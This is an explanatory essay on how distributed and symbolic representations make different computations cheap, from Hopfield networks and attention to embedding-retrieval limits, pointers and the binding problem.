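# Distributed and symbolic representations: which computations each makes easy, and what that means for explaining trained neural networks

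## What is a representational format, and how can it make a computation easy or hard?

A representational format is the way a system encodes information, not the information itself. The numerals "12", "XII" and "1100" (in binary) all stand for twelve, and a computer or a brain can likewise hold one fact in several forms. Cognitive science and artificial intelligence have mostly argued over two families of format. Symbolic formats use discrete tokens that rules combine into structures, much as grammar combines words into sentences. Distributed formats use patterns of activity across many simple units. The format determines which operations are easy and affects what an observer can learn by examining the system's internals. This second effect matters for neural networks because their designers choose the architecture and the training procedure but do not write the internal codes that training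 produces.

By the 1980s, each format had its own school of researchers. *Symbolic versus Subsymbolic Computation and Representation* (Eliasmith and Bechtel, 2003) traces both schools to 11 September 1956. At a symposium on information theory that day, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon presented a program that proved theorems by manipulating formulas, and another group presented a simulation of neurons that organise themselves into assemblies. Newell and Simon later claimed that a physical system of symbols has everything that intelligent action requires. Connectionists such as David Rumelhart, James McClelland and Geoffrey Hinton built networks of neuron-like units that learn by adjusting their connections. Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn objected in 1988 that such networks could not explain why anyone who understands "John loves the girl" also understands "the girl loves John". In *Logical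 vs. Analogical or Symbolic vs. Connectionist or Neat vs. Scruffy*, Marvin Minsky (1990) argued that the symbolic systems of the day were too rigid to handle exceptions and the networks too weakly structured to parse a sentence, and he wanted machines that combined the two.

### Units, weights and transformers

A unit in a neural network holds one number, its activation. To compute it, the unit multiplies each incoming activation by a weight (a number that belongs to the connection), adds the products, and passes the total through a fixed function, often one that replaces negative totals with zero. The activations of *n* units, taken in order, form an activation vector, which one can also picture as a point in *n*-dimensional space. The multiply-and-add step is a dot product. For activations *x* and weights *w*,

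w · x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

For vectors of equal length, the dot product is largest when they point the same way and zero when they are at right angles. A unit's weighted sum is the dot product of its input and its weights, so it measures how well the two patterns match. Training makes many small changes to the weights, each of which reduces the network's error.

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a starting vector. A stack of layers then updates these vectors. The running vector at each token's position is called the residual stream, and every layer reads from it and adds its result back. Within a layer, attention moves information between positions. It takes dot products between a "query" vector at one position and "key" vectors at others, and brings in the most information from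 the positions with the largest dot products. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) processes each position separately. It computes weighted sums, applies a non-linear function to them, and then computes weighted sums of the results.

### Local, distributed and symbolic

The 1986 chapter *Distributed Representations*, by Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, gives the standard definitions. In a local representation, one unit stands for one item. In a distributed representation, each item is a pattern over many units, and each unit takes part in the patterns of many items.

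Ferrone and Zanzotto (2020), in *Symbolic, Distributed, and Distributional Representations for Natural Language Processing*, illustrate local and distributed codes with a vocabulary of seven words and two brackets. The local code gives each of these nine symbols a vector with a single 1 and eight 0s. Adding the vectors for "a cat swallows a mouse" gives a vector of word counts. Its dot product with the vector for "a mouse eats some cheese" is 3, with "mouse" contributing one and the repeated "a" contributing two. The sum doesn't record word order, so "a mouse swallows a cat" produces the same vector. Their distributed code describes each symbol by its number of vowels, consonants and non-alphabetic characters, so "mouse" becomes (3, 2, 0) and "cat" becomes (1, 2, 0). This code needs three numbers per symbol instead of nine, and it places some words closer together than others, whereas the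 local code puts every pair at the same distance. However, "eats" and "some" both become (2, 2, 0), so no computation that uses only these vectors can distinguish them.

These collisions come from the choice of features, not from distributed representation in general. Ferrone and Zanzotto also describe random projection, which gives each symbol a random vector with fewer dimensions than there are symbols. Another matrix multiplication approximately recovers the original symbol, and more dimensions make the recovery more accurate.

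A representation is symbolic when it consists of discrete tokens that a system can copy, compare exactly, refer to, and combine by rules of structure. This is independent of whether the representation is local or distributed, though people often confuse the two distinctions. A network with one unit each for "cat", "mouse" and "swallows" has a fully local code but no syntax, because activating all three units doesn't specify who swallowed whom. An ordinary computer uses distributed codes as symbols. It stores the letter A as the bits 01000001, B as 01000010 and C as 01000011, so each letter is a pattern over eight bits and each bit is used in many letters. A differs from C by one bit and from B by two, but this makes no difference to a program that compares letters for equality. Being symbolic is also different from being digital, since nearly all connectionist models run on digital numbers,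 as Eliasmith and Bechtel point out.

Hinton and colleagues thought it more fruitful to see distributed representation as one way of implementing symbolic schemes, such as semantic networks, in parallel hardware, and they warned against treating it as a rival to those schemes. They added that this implementation brings abilities of its own, including automatic generalisation.

The philosopher Tim van Gelder took the contrary view in *Why distributed representation is inherently non-symbolic* (1990). His argument depends largely on how he defines distribution. In his thesis, *Distributed Representation*, its essence is semantic superposition, which means that the same resources carry several contents at once. The weights of a typical network fit this definition well because, as *Distributed vs. local representation* notes, one set of weights holds many associations between inputs and outputs.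 A computer's byte does not fit, since it holds one letter at a time and the next letter has its own byte. Van Gelder also distinguished two ways of building a complex representation. Concatenation puts the parts side by side and leaves them intact, as writing does. Functional composition only requires a reliable process that produces the whole from the parts. If symbols need concatenation, and superposed contents have no separate places to be put side by side, then a superposed code cannot be symbolic.

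Part of this disagreement is about definitions, because a byte is distributed under Hinton and colleagues' definition but not under van Gelder's. The substantive part is whether a system can process structure properly when the constituents have no separate places. Superposition does not neatly separate the two schools, as LibreTexts' *Local versus Distributed Representations* objects, citing models that represent a concept as a collection of features.

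### The same information at a different cost

Two representations are informationally equivalent if all the information in each can be inferred from the other. They are computationally equivalent if, in addition, whatever follows easily and quickly from one follows easily and quickly from the other. *Informational equivalence but computational differences* (Waszek, 2023) traces these terms to a 1978 paper by Simon, written during a dispute over whether the mind contains images. Larkin and Simon (1987) then applied them to diagrams in *Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words*.

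A set of sentences and a diagram that describe the same problem about ropes and pulleys meet the first condition but not the second. A solver using the sentences must search the list for the several statements needed to apply a law of mechanics, and these may be far apart. The diagram groups information by location, so the facts about one pulley are together and the next relevant fact is often adjacent.

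David Marr made a similar point about numerals in his book *Vision* (1982). The Arabic numeral 37 shows how the number breaks down into powers of ten, and the binary numeral 100101 shows how it breaks down into powers of two. A reader can therefore tell at a glance whether an Arabic numeral is a power of ten or a binary numeral is a power of two, but not the reverse. Roman numerals are good for counting and adding. To add XXIII and XII, one pools the letters and trades five I's for a V, which gives XXXV. Curzon's *Why the Romans were pants at maths* explains that multiplying with Roman numerals requires convoluted procedures. Arabic and binary numerals have columns, which suit them to long multiplication because it works column by column.

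Whether a format makes a computation easy or hard depends on the programs that use it. Larkin and Simon define a representation as data together with the programs that operate on it, and they remark that students who lack rules for drawing inferences from diagrams will find diagrams largely useless. Waszek reads Simon's account as characterising a representation by its fast operations, so that formats can only be compared relative to a particular way of using them. He imagines a university that shelves its student files by number. Finding a file by number takes the same time however many students enrol, while finding one by name may mean opening every file. The archivists can fix this by reshelving the files alphabetically or by writing an index from names to numbers. Staff who see only how fast files arrive cannot tell which fix the archivists chose. Anyone who infers a network's internal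 format from its performance faces the same ambiguity.

### Explicit information

Ease of recovery also gives a usable meaning to "explicit". The everyday meaning, information in plain view, is hard to apply to a mind or a network, which has no obvious surface. In 1990 David Kirsh proposed that how explicitly a representation encodes something depends on how much computation a given system needs to extract it. The numeral "5" represents five explicitly. The phrase "fifth root of 3125" represents it less explicitly, because the reader has to work it out. A reader who has memorised the powers of five can recall it, so explicitness depends on the reader as well as the code. Others also require some structure. *Explicitness with psychological ground* defends an intermediate position, on which explicitness comes in degrees but the information must still have a certain form. Neither account covers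 tacit knowledge, which appears in what a system does but has no separable encoding.

Every unit in a neural network begins by computing a weighted sum of its inputs, so it is natural to call a property easy to compute from an activation vector if a single weighted sum can pick it out. Suppose one unit is 1 for red things and 0 for blue things, and another is 1 for round things and 0 for square things. A weight of 1 on the colour unit and 0 on the shape unit picks out the red things. But no weighted sum, compared with a threshold *t*, can pick out the things that are either red and round or blue and square. The sum would have to exceed *t* for (1, 1) and (0, 0), so w₁ + w₂ > t and 0 > t, which add up to w₁ + w₂ > 2t. It would also have to be at most *t* for (1, 0) and (0, 1), so w₁ ≤ t and w₂ ≤ t, which add up to w₁ + w₂ ≤ 2t and contradict the first result. The two units contain all the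 information needed to identify these things, but the network needs another layer to extract it.

A local code with one unit for each combination solves the problem, because a weighted sum can then select any set of combinations. But it needs four units here instead of two, and with ten such properties it would need 1,024 instead of ten.

Distributed codes also differ in which computations they make easy. Anthropic's 2023 note *Distributed Representations* separates two ideas that the term covers. Composition describes an item by a combination of independent properties, as in the colour and shape example. Superposition, in the narrower sense now common in work on trained networks, represents more features than there are dimensions by letting their directions overlap slightly. The two differ in how they generalise and in which functions a weighted sum can compute from them, and Anthropic finds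 a trade-off between them. Minsky had informally made the general point that the further a feature lies from the surface of a representation, the harder it is to exploit.

### What "easy" can mean

People often claim that a format makes a computation easy without saying how they measure ease, and a computation can be easy by one measure and hard by another. Adding a million numbers takes 999,999 additions in any order, but only 20 sequential steps if enough processors add pairs in parallel. A transformer's number of layers sets a hard limit on how many sequential steps it can take in one pass.

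Separately, formats differ in how many units they need. A local code needs a million units to represent a million items, whereas 20 on/off units are enough because they have 1,048,576 possible patterns. A single unit with a million distinguishable levels would also be enough in theory, but it would need a precision of one part in a million, so slight noise would turn one item into another.

A computation can also be easy to specify but hard to learn, if training cannot find the solution. Frank Rosenblatt, who built an early network called the perceptron, proved in 1962 that his learning procedure would find suitable weights for its one trainable layer whenever such weights existed. He also knew that further layers would overcome the perceptron's limits but, as Eliasmith and Bechtel relate, he lacked a general rule for training them. Researchers did not have one in common use until the mid-1980s.

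### A directory of a million people

Suppose there are three ways to store a directory of a million names and a few facts about each person.

The first is a list in alphabetical order. A search compares the wanted name with the middle entry, discards the half that cannot contain it, and repeats. About 20 comparisons are enough for a million names, since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. A hash table is faster because it applies a fixed arithmetical function to the letters of the name to get the record's address. Two names occasionally yield the same address, so each address may hold a short list, but the average search takes about one step if the table has enough spare room. The third is a set of feature vectors. Each vector has 676 numbers for the name, one for every possible pair of adjacent letters, with a 1 if the pair occurs in the name and a 0 if it does not. A few more numbers record age, occupation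 and so on.

| Format | Exact name | Misspelt name | Someone like this person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorted list | About 20 comparisons | Lands nearby only if the error comes late in the name | Full scan |
| Hash table | About one step | Wrong address | Full scan |
| Feature vectors | A million dot products, with possible ties | A million dot products | A million dot products |

The vectors are wasteful and unreliable for looking up an exact name. "Nana" and "Anan" contain the same letter pairs, *na* and *an*, so their vectors are identical. The vectors are therefore not strictly informationally equivalent to the list unless the keeper also stores the spelling of each name.

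If the name is misspelled, the vectors become the better format for finding it. The hash function sends "Jonson" to an address unrelated to Johnson's. The vectors for "Jonson" and "Johnson" share four letter pairs (*jo*, *on*, *ns*, *so*), while "Jonson" and "Jackson" share two, so the dot products are 4 and 2 and the intended name scores higher. Hinton and colleagues explain that hash coding works when the cues are free of errors and whoever maintains the table knows in advance which combinations of cues people will use. If a cue may be wrong, a mismatch no longer rules out a candidate, so the search loses its quickest way to eliminate candidates.

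Symbolic formats can still be used to find near matches. A program can generate every string that differs from "Jonson" by one dropped, added, changed or swapped letter, and look up each one in the hash table. There are only a few hundred of these strings, so this takes little computation. Allowing two errors raises the number to tens of thousands. The method also requires someone to decide beforehand what counts as a small error.

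A spelling rule doesn't help with a request for "someone like this person." Sorting by name groups similar names and sorting by age groups similar ages, but neither order reflects overall resemblance. The vector format handles the request with the same operation it used for the misspelling, applied to the numbers for age and occupation. Computer scientists use the term content-addressable memory for retrieving an item from part of its content in this way. The quality of the answer depends on the features, because the keeper decides what counts as similar by choosing the numbers. Minsky observed that two armchairs of the same shape are alike for sitting in but may be quite different in weight or cost.

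How much longer a vector search over the names takes than a search of the sorted list depends on the hardware. On a machine that does one operation at a time, the vector search takes more than a billion multiplications and additions, while the sorted list takes about 20 comparisons. With unlimited parallel hardware, the vector search takes one round of multiplications, about ten rounds to add up each set of 676 products in pairs, and about 20 more to find the largest of a million totals. The total is roughly 31 rounds, close to the 20 for the sorted list.

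## Why is finding the closest match cheap with distributed patterns?

The directory of feature vectors still stores each person's vector in a separate place, and a search visits every place. Hinton and colleagues were interested in a memory without separate places. They started by observing that people can recall things from partial descriptions. When asked for an actor who is intelligent and a politician, many people quickly think of a name, even if part of the description is wrong. A conventional computer memory needs an item's address first, and in the directory, hashing the misspelt "Jonson" gave the wrong address.

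In this kind of distributed memory, all items share the same group of units. To store an item, a learning rule slightly changes many connections so that the item's pattern becomes stable, meaning that the active pattern sustains itself. A partial description switches on some of the units, which act on the others through the connections until the whole group settles into a stable pattern, ideally the stored one that best fits the description. When a pattern is inactive, the network holds only the connection weights that can re-create it, and each weight contributes to many patterns.

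### Hopfield networks

John Hopfield (1982), in *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities*, gave a version of this memory simple enough to work through by hand. As an example, he said such a memory should return the full reference to a 1941 physics paper from the fragment "& Wannier, (1941)", and ideally from the misspelling "Vannier, (1941)" as well.

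In the simplest variant, each unit has the value +1 or −1 and connects to every other unit. The weight between units *i* and *j*, after storing patterns A, B and so on, is

Tᵢⱼ = AᵢAⱼ + BᵢBⱼ + …  (with Tᵢᵢ = 0)

where Aᵢ is the value of unit *i* in pattern A. Each stored pattern raises the weight by 1 if the two units have the same value in it, and lowers the weight by 1 if they differ. To retrieve a pattern, one sets the units to the cue *x* and updates them one at a time in random order. The unit being updated computes the weighted sum

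hᵢ = Σⱼ Tᵢⱼxⱼ

and becomes +1 if the sum is positive or −1 if it is negative. Substituting the storage rule into this sum shows why the procedure finds a match. With *n* stored patterns,

hᵢ = (A · x)Aᵢ + (B · x)Bᵢ + … − nxᵢ

The dot product A · x is the overlap between A and the current state. Every stored pattern pushes unit *i* towards its own value, and the patterns that most resemble the current state push hardest. (The last term appears because units have no connections to themselves.)

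Suppose a network of eight units stores two patterns, A = (+ + + + + + + +) and B = (+ + + + − − − −). The weight between two units in the same half of the row is 2, because A and B each add 1. The weight between units in different halves is 0, because A adds 1 and B subtracts 1. Flipping the last unit of A gives the cue (+ + + + + + + −). The cue matches A at seven units and B at five, so its overlaps with them (matches minus mismatches) are 6 and 2. The last unit receives 2 from each of the three others in its half, a total of 6, and changes to +1. The other units in that half receive 2 + 2 − 2 = 2, and the units in the first half receive 6, so they all stay at +1. The network recovers A whichever unit updates first.

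To show that the network always settles, Hopfield defined a quantity that he compared to the energy of a physical system:

E = −½ Σᵢⱼ Tᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ

If unit *i* changes by Δxᵢ, the energy changes by −Δxᵢhᵢ. A unit only changes towards the sign of hᵢ, so Δxᵢ and hᵢ have the same sign and the energy falls. The network has finitely many states, so the energy must eventually stop falling, at a state where no single change would lower it. In the example, the energy falls from −12 at the cue to −24 at A. The argument requires the weight from *i* to *j* to equal the weight from *j* to *i*, which the storage rule guarantees.

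The network can also settle in the wrong state. The negatives of A and B are stable too, because reversing every unit leaves the energy unchanged. The cue (+ + + + + + − −) has an overlap of 4 with both A and B, and the order of updates determines which one the network reaches. Hopfield simulated networks of 30 units with five stored patterns and started them from random states. About 85% of the trials ended in a stored pattern or its negative, and 10% ended in stable states with no obvious meaning.

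### Capacity

Because the patterns share weights, each one adds noise to the recall of the others. When the units are in pattern A, A contributes N − 1 to the sum at each of the N units, with the correct sign. If the patterns are random, the other patterns' contributions are as likely to be positive as negative, and their total is typically about √(nN) in size. A's contribution is then about √(N/n) times the noise, so errors become more common as n grows.

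In Hopfield's simulations with 100 units, the network could almost always recall five patterns exactly. With 15 patterns, about half led to stable states with fewer than five wrong units, and the rest drifted to quite different states. He put the practical limit at about 0.15N patterns for N units. *Hopfield Networks is All You Need* (Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues, 2020) cites a limit of about 0.138N if small errors are acceptable, and less than N/(4 log N) if every pattern must be exactly stable. For 1,000 units, that is 138 patterns and about 36. Exceeding the capacity makes all the patterns irretrievable, including the old ones. Similar patterns can fail below capacity. In a network of 100 units with eight patterns, two that differed at 30 units usually both survived, while two that differed at only 10 often merged.

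The number of weights in a Hopfield network depends on the length of its patterns, so storing many more patterns means using longer ones. Pentti Kanerva's sparse distributed memory, introduced in 1988, removes this restriction. Its addresses are long binary words of, for example, 1,000 bits. There are far too many possible addresses for each to have its own storage location, so the memory uses a much smaller number of locations with addresses spread across the space. Each location has one counter per bit of the stored word. To write a word, the memory updates the counters at every location whose address is within a set number of bits of the write address, raising a counter for a 1 and lowering it for a 0. To read, it adds up each bit's counters across all the locations near the read address and converts each total to a 1 or a 0. A read address with a few wrong bits selects mostly the same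 locations, so the wanted word still dominates the totals.

Both kinds of memory tolerate errors because unrelated long patterns are very far apart. Kanerva's *Fully Distributed Representation* uses random words of 10,000 bits. Two such words differ in 50% of their bits on average, with a standard deviation of half a percentage point. A copy with 25% of its bits wrong is therefore 50 standard deviations closer to the original than an unrelated word would be on average, so the nearest known word is almost always the original.

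### From Hopfield networks to attention

Capacity also rises if the best match gets a larger advantage. Apart from a constant, the energy of a Hopfield network is minus half the sum of the squared overlaps. As Ramsauer and colleagues recount, Dmitry Krotov and Hopfield replaced the square with a higher power in 2016 and called the result a dense associative memory. With power *p*, capacity grows in proportion to Nᵖ⁻¹. In 2017, another group replaced the power with an exponential function and reached a capacity of 2^(N/2).

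In the worked example, A and B push on each unit of the classical network in proportion to their overlaps, 6 and 2, so A pushes three times as hard. If the energy uses cubes, the push is roughly proportional to the squared overlap, and the ratio is 9 to 1. With exponentials, it is e⁶ to e², or about 55 to 1. A larger ratio lets the network store more patterns in the same units before the combined noise from the other patterns overwhelms the right one.

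Ramsauer and colleagues extended the exponential version from ±1 to continuous values. *Self-Attention Based Semantic Decomposition in Vector Symbolic Architectures* (2024) sets the old and new update rules side by side. If the columns of a matrix X are the stored patterns, they are

classical: x ← sign(X Xᵀx)

continuous: x ← X softmax(β Xᵀx)

In both rules, Xᵀx is the list of overlaps. Softmax takes the exponential of each number and divides it by the sum of the exponentials, which gives positive weights that add up to 1. The constant β controls how strongly the largest overlap dominates. With β = 1, overlaps of 6 and 2 become weights of 0.982 for A and 0.018 for B. The new state is +1 at the first four units and 0.964 at the last four, so one step has nearly corrected the flipped unit.

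Attention in a transformer has the same form, because it uses a softmax to turn the dot products of query and keys into weights. The stored patterns correspond to the keys, the cue to the query, and β to the usual scaling factor, one over the square root of the key's dimension. Attention also has separate "value" vectors, so it can match the query to one vector and return another. Ramsauer and colleagues proved that one step is enough to retrieve a pattern when the patterns are well separated, with an error that shrinks exponentially as the separation grows. If several patterns are similar, the rule returns something close to their average, and if none stands out, something close to the average of all the patterns. Retrieval is never quite exact because the softmax gives every pattern some weight, but *Sparse and Structured Hopfield Networks* (2024) shows that other functions allow exact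 retrieval while keeping the exponential capacity.

The larger capacity requires more storage, because the continuous rule uses X itself, which contains every pattern separately, while a classical network merges its patterns into one set of weights and can then discard the originals. The rule's exponential capacity is the number of patterns it can tell apart in a given number of dimensions, not the number that fit in a fixed amount of memory. Because it keeps the patterns separate, the rule is closer to the directory of feature vectors than to the memory that Hinton and colleagues described. Whether trained transformers use attention for exact lookup is a separate, empirical question.

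### Chimpanzees, gorillas and onions

Someone who learns that chimpanzees like onions will probably think it more likely that gorillas like them too. Hinton and colleagues use this example to explain how distributed memories generalise. Suppose an output unit represents liking onions, and a learning rule adjusts its weights until the chimpanzee pattern *c* produces an output of 1. The smallest change that does this adds c/(c · c) to the weights. For the gorilla pattern *g*, the output then changes by

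(g · c)/(c · c)

If the patterns overlap, the network's estimate for gorillas rises without any further step. People call this generalisation when the result is useful. When the task is to memorise unrelated facts, the same effect is an error, and they call it interference. Patterns at right angles don't overlap, so using them prevents both interference and generalisation.

A few more facts about apes produce both effects. Suppose half of each ape's pattern is common to all apes and the other halves do not overlap. Learning about chimpanzees raises the output for gorillas from 0 to 0.5. Learning next that gibbons do not like onions lowers it to 0.25, and learning the same about orangutans lowers it to 0.125, which is still above zero, as the chapter predicts. But the output for chimpanzees has also dropped, from 1 to 0.625, although the network was given no new facts about them. Repeated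 training on all three facts brings chimpanzees back to 1 and the other two species to 0, and leaves gorillas at 0.25. By then, most of the knowledge about onions is in the weights from the part of the pattern that only chimpanzees have.

In a network with one unit per species, changing the chimpanzee unit's connections doesn't affect how the network responds to gorillas. To change this, the designer can add a process that spreads activation from each unit to units for similar concepts. Hinton and colleagues point out that activating a concept then turns on many units, which makes the network hard to distinguish from one with distributed representations.

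Sharing weights also makes remembering something less distinct from reconstructing it. Hinton and colleagues suggest thinking of each weight as a small, plausible inference from one feature to another. A stable pattern is a genuine memory if its stability comes from changes the network made to those inferences when the pattern occurred, and a confabulation if it comes from changes made for several other patterns. They note that people also tend to mix recall with plausible reconstruction.

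The eight-unit network can confabulate if it stores a third pattern, C = (+ + − − + + − −). The state (+ + + + + + − −), which was a tie between A and B, is now stable even though nobody stored it. It takes the majority value of A, B and C at each unit. Its energy is −12, compared with −20 for each of the three, so here a calculation over the whole network can distinguish it from the stored patterns. But no unit's output shows that it was never stored. A Hopfield network always settles into some state, whereas an ordinary database can report that it has no matching record. For the same reason, an observer cannot list the memory's contents by reading its weights in order. The observer has to present cues, see where the network settles, and then work out which of the resulting states were stored.

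### The cost of a search

Comparing a cue in full with *M* items of *d* numbers each takes *M* × *d* multiplications on any hardware. Parallel processors reduce the number of sequential steps, but not the number of multiplications.

A Hopfield network never goes through a list of stored patterns, but it usually does more arithmetic than a search that does. Updating all N units once takes about N² multiplications. At its practical capacity the network holds about 0.138N patterns, and comparing the cue with each of them directly would take 0.138N² multiplications, about a seventh as many. With 100 units and 13 patterns, one round of updates takes 9,900 multiplications and the direct comparison takes 1,300. The network's advantage is that each unit needs only its own weights and inputs, so hardware with very many slow, simple processors, such as a brain, can update the units in parallel and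 find a match in few steps.

A serial machine can do less work if it is allowed to miss the closest match occasionally. Locality-sensitive hashing uses a hash function that, unlike the directory's, tends to send similar items to the same address. One version draws a random direction and records whether a vector's dot product with it is positive or negative. Two vectors at an angle θ (in degrees) get the same sign with probability 1 − θ/180. The signs for sixteen random directions form a 16-bit address.

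Suppose we are searching a million vectors for one that is 20 degrees from the cue. That vector has about a 15% chance of sharing the cue's 16-bit address, while an unrelated vector, at 90 degrees, has about a 1 in 65,536 chance. With 20 tables, each using its own random directions, the search finds the wanted vector in at least one table about 96% of the time, along with roughly 300 unrelated vectors. It needs 320 dot products to compute the addresses and about 300 more to check the candidates, instead of a million. It misses the wanted vector about 4% of the time, and more often if the closest vector is farther from the cue.

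Such indexes only speed up a search through existing vectors. If a question's vector is far from its answer's, no index can systematically recover the match. *VecDBLens (2026)*, a method for diagnosing faults in vector databases, first measures the quality of exact search and then how much of that quality each approximate index preserves.

### What a set of vectors cannot return

The keeper of the directory decided what counts as similar by choosing the features. Minsky argued that even networks with as little built-in structure as possible also contain an assumption about which things are similar. He thought a problem-solver needs different notions of similarity for its goals, its knowledge of the subject, and its procedures. A fixed set of vectors with a fixed dot product gives only one ranking for each cue. A system can change the ranking by changing the cue, so it matters how many different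 answers the vectors allow.

Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, studied this for modern search systems. Many of these use a neural network to turn each document into one vector, its embedding. They turn the query into another vector and return the documents with the largest dot products. Suppose there are *n* documents, and every possible set of *k* documents is the right answer to some query. Suppose also that the right documents must score at least 2γ higher than the rest, with all vectors of length 1. Then the number of dimensions *d* must satisfy

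d ≥ log(number of sets of k documents) / log(1 + 1/γ)

The proof is a packing argument. Two queries with different right answers must be at least 2γ apart, since otherwise they could not rank the documents differently by the required amount. Balls of radius γ around each query therefore do not overlap. They all fit inside a larger ball of radius 1 + γ, which in d dimensions has room for at most (1 + 1/γ)ᵈ of them. For a million documents and γ = 0.1, the embeddings need at least 12 dimensions if each answer has two documents, 425 if it has 100, and 3,296 if it has 1,000. The largest embeddings in research have about 4,096 dimensions.

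Weller and colleagues built a dataset called LIMIT to test actual models. It has 50,000 short profiles of people and what they like, and 1,000 queries of the form "who likes X?", each with exactly two correct profiles. All of the correct answers come from just 46 profiles, and the queries cover nearly all of the 1,035 possible pairs of these. The single-vector models struggled to place even 20% of the correct profiles among their top 100 results. BM25, a standard formula that scores documents by the query words they contain, came close to a perfect score.

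BM25 in effect uses a local code with one dimension per word, so it can pick out any profile that contains the right word but can't recognise a different word with the same meaning. In a version with only the 46 profiles, replacing the liked items with synonyms lowered BM25's score by more than 89% and that of Qwen3, an embedding model, by 38.9%. Exact word matching and vector similarity therefore fail on different versions of the same questions, much as the hash table and the feature vectors did in the directory.

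The dimension bound does not explain why the embedding models did so badly. When Weller and colleagues adjusted the vectors directly to fit the answers, without any text, 12 dimensions were enough for the 46 profiles. The models they tested had between 1,024 and 4,096 dimensions and still failed on those 46, which they acknowledge points to other weaknesses. Training a model on similar questions about different items raised the share of correct profiles in the top ten only from near zero to 2.8% at most. A large language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered all 1,000 queries correctly when it could read the 46 profiles and the queries together.

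Several replies in 2026 also consider factors other than the number of dimensions. In *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?*, Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026) proved that achieving the best possible margin between right and wrong documents requires a number of dimensions proportional to k log(n/k), and that this many is enough. When k, the number of right documents per query, is small, this grows only slowly with n, the size of the collection. If any positive margin will do, 2k + 1 dimensions are enough, so five would suffice for LIMIT. But for 50,000 documents the known construction guarantees a margin of only about 10⁻²⁰, which rounding errors would erase. They also found that a different training objective succeeded in far fewer dimensions than the one Weller and colleagues had used for their main experiments with freely adjusted vectors, so those experiments partly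 measured the effect of the training method.

*Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard Even When Vector Retrieval Is Geometrically Easy (2026)* cites two other groups who concluded that geometry is not the main difficulty in LIMIT. It also shows theoretically that suitable vectors can exist even when a broad class of learning algorithms cannot efficiently find the function that maps queries to those vectors. LIMIT assigns the liked items at random, so learning which people like one item does not help a model predict who likes another. The ability of vectors to exploit similarity is therefore of little help on this data.

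Another approach is to give each document several vectors, often one per token. The search finds the best match for each query vector among the document's vectors and adds up the scores. One such model did much better on LIMIT than the single-vector models but was far from solving it. Agarwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Needs Multivectors*, constructed ranking problems for which single vectors must be exponentially large while a moderate number of small vectors is enough. On their benchmark, further training improved single-vector models only marginally but improved multi-vector models substantially. Using several vectors separates parts of a document that a single vector would merge, but this requires storing and comparing many more numbers.

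## Why are exact lookup and nested structure cheap with symbols, and how can a vector imitate them?

Storing several vectors per document keeps the document's parts separate but doesn't record how they relate. Computers record relations by giving everything in memory an address.

### Addresses and pointers

A computer's memory is a row of numbered cells, and a cell's number is its address. A record is a block of neighbouring cells that holds the facts about one thing. Suppose we add a field for each person's father to the directory of a million people. The field holds a pointer, which is the address of the father's record, rather than a copy of his details.

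| Address | Name | Born | Father |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4096 | John | 1990 | 7310 |
| 7310 | Robert | 1962 | 212 |
| 212 | Henry | 1935 | none |

To find the birth year of John's grandfather, a program reads John's record, goes to address 7310, reads Robert's record, goes to address 212 and finds 1935 in Henry's record. Following *k* pointers takes *k* further reads, whether the memory holds three records or a million. A larger memory only needs longer pointers. 20 bits are enough for a million records and 30 for a billion. The reads must happen in order, because the program doesn't have Henry's address until it has read Robert's record. Parallel processors can follow a long chain faster only by working on every record at once. In one round, they could replace each record's pointer to the father with a pointer to the grandfather, and in the next round with a pointer to the ancestor four generations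 back.

Access by address is exact. The hardware selects a cell by its address without comparing the cell's contents with anything, so an address with one wrong bit leads to an unrelated record. To check whether two people have the same father, a program compares two 20-bit pointers without reading the father's record. A pointer's size doesn't depend on the size of what it points to, so 20 bits can stand for a person or a whole library catalogue.

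Newell, Rosenbloom and Laird (1989), in *Symbolic architectures for cognition*, define symbols by this ability. In their account, a symbol token is a pattern in one structure that gives access to another structure elsewhere in memory. A system needs such tokens because it cannot gather everything relevant to a computation in one place beforehand. It would have to do the computation first to know exactly which knowledge it would use. They also require that a system be able to change pieces of its memory independently, because facts about the world vary independently. The distributed memory in the example of apes and onions does not meet this requirement, because facts about some apes changed its answers about others.

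Newell and Simon traced this idea of a symbol to list processing, a style of programming that began in 1956. In a 1976 lecture excerpted in *Lecture 2 Quotes*, they explained that computers with directly addressable memory had given the symbol a physical form, the address. Newell later described Lisp, the best-known list-processing language, as a close approximation to a pure symbol system (quoted by Port in *`Physical Symbol Systems' and Human Cognition*).

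Pointers also let a program nest structures with little extra memory. A program can store "dog bites man" as a record with three fields, for the agent, the verb and the patient (the one acted on). "Mary says that dog bites man" needs one more record, whose patient field points to the first. Each further layer, such as "John doubts that Mary says…", adds another three fields.

Programs process nested structures with a stack, a list that grows and shrinks only at one end. In "the man the dog bit left", the inner clause "the dog bit" comes before the outer clause's verb, "left". When the program reaches the inner clause, it puts the address of where it stopped on the stack and runs the same procedure on that clause, which programmers call recursion. It then takes the top address off the stack and resumes the outer clause. Each level of nesting adds one address, so one short procedure can handle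 any depth that the memory has room for.

C. R. Gallistel and Adam Philip King argued in *Memory and the Computational Brain* (2009) that brains, too, must have a memory they can write to and read from by address. They argued mainly from what animal behaviour requires, and neuroscientists have not agreed on a mechanism for such a memory.

### The binding problem

Suppose a network represents the position of a dot with two groups of units, one for the horizontal coordinate and one for the vertical. A dot at (x₁, y₁) turns on one unit in each group. Dots at (x₁, y₁) and (x₂, y₂) turn on the same four units as dots at (x₁, y₂) and (x₂, y₁), so the activity doesn't record which *x* goes with which *y*. Hinton and colleagues call this the binding problem. A computer avoids it by giving each dot its own record, with the dot's two coordinates in neighbouring memory cells.

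A network can avoid it by having one unit for each combination of coordinates, but the number of units grows quickly, as in the earlier example of colour and shape. Two groups of 50 units can distinguish 50 positions along each axis, but having one unit for each combination of those positions takes 2,500 units.

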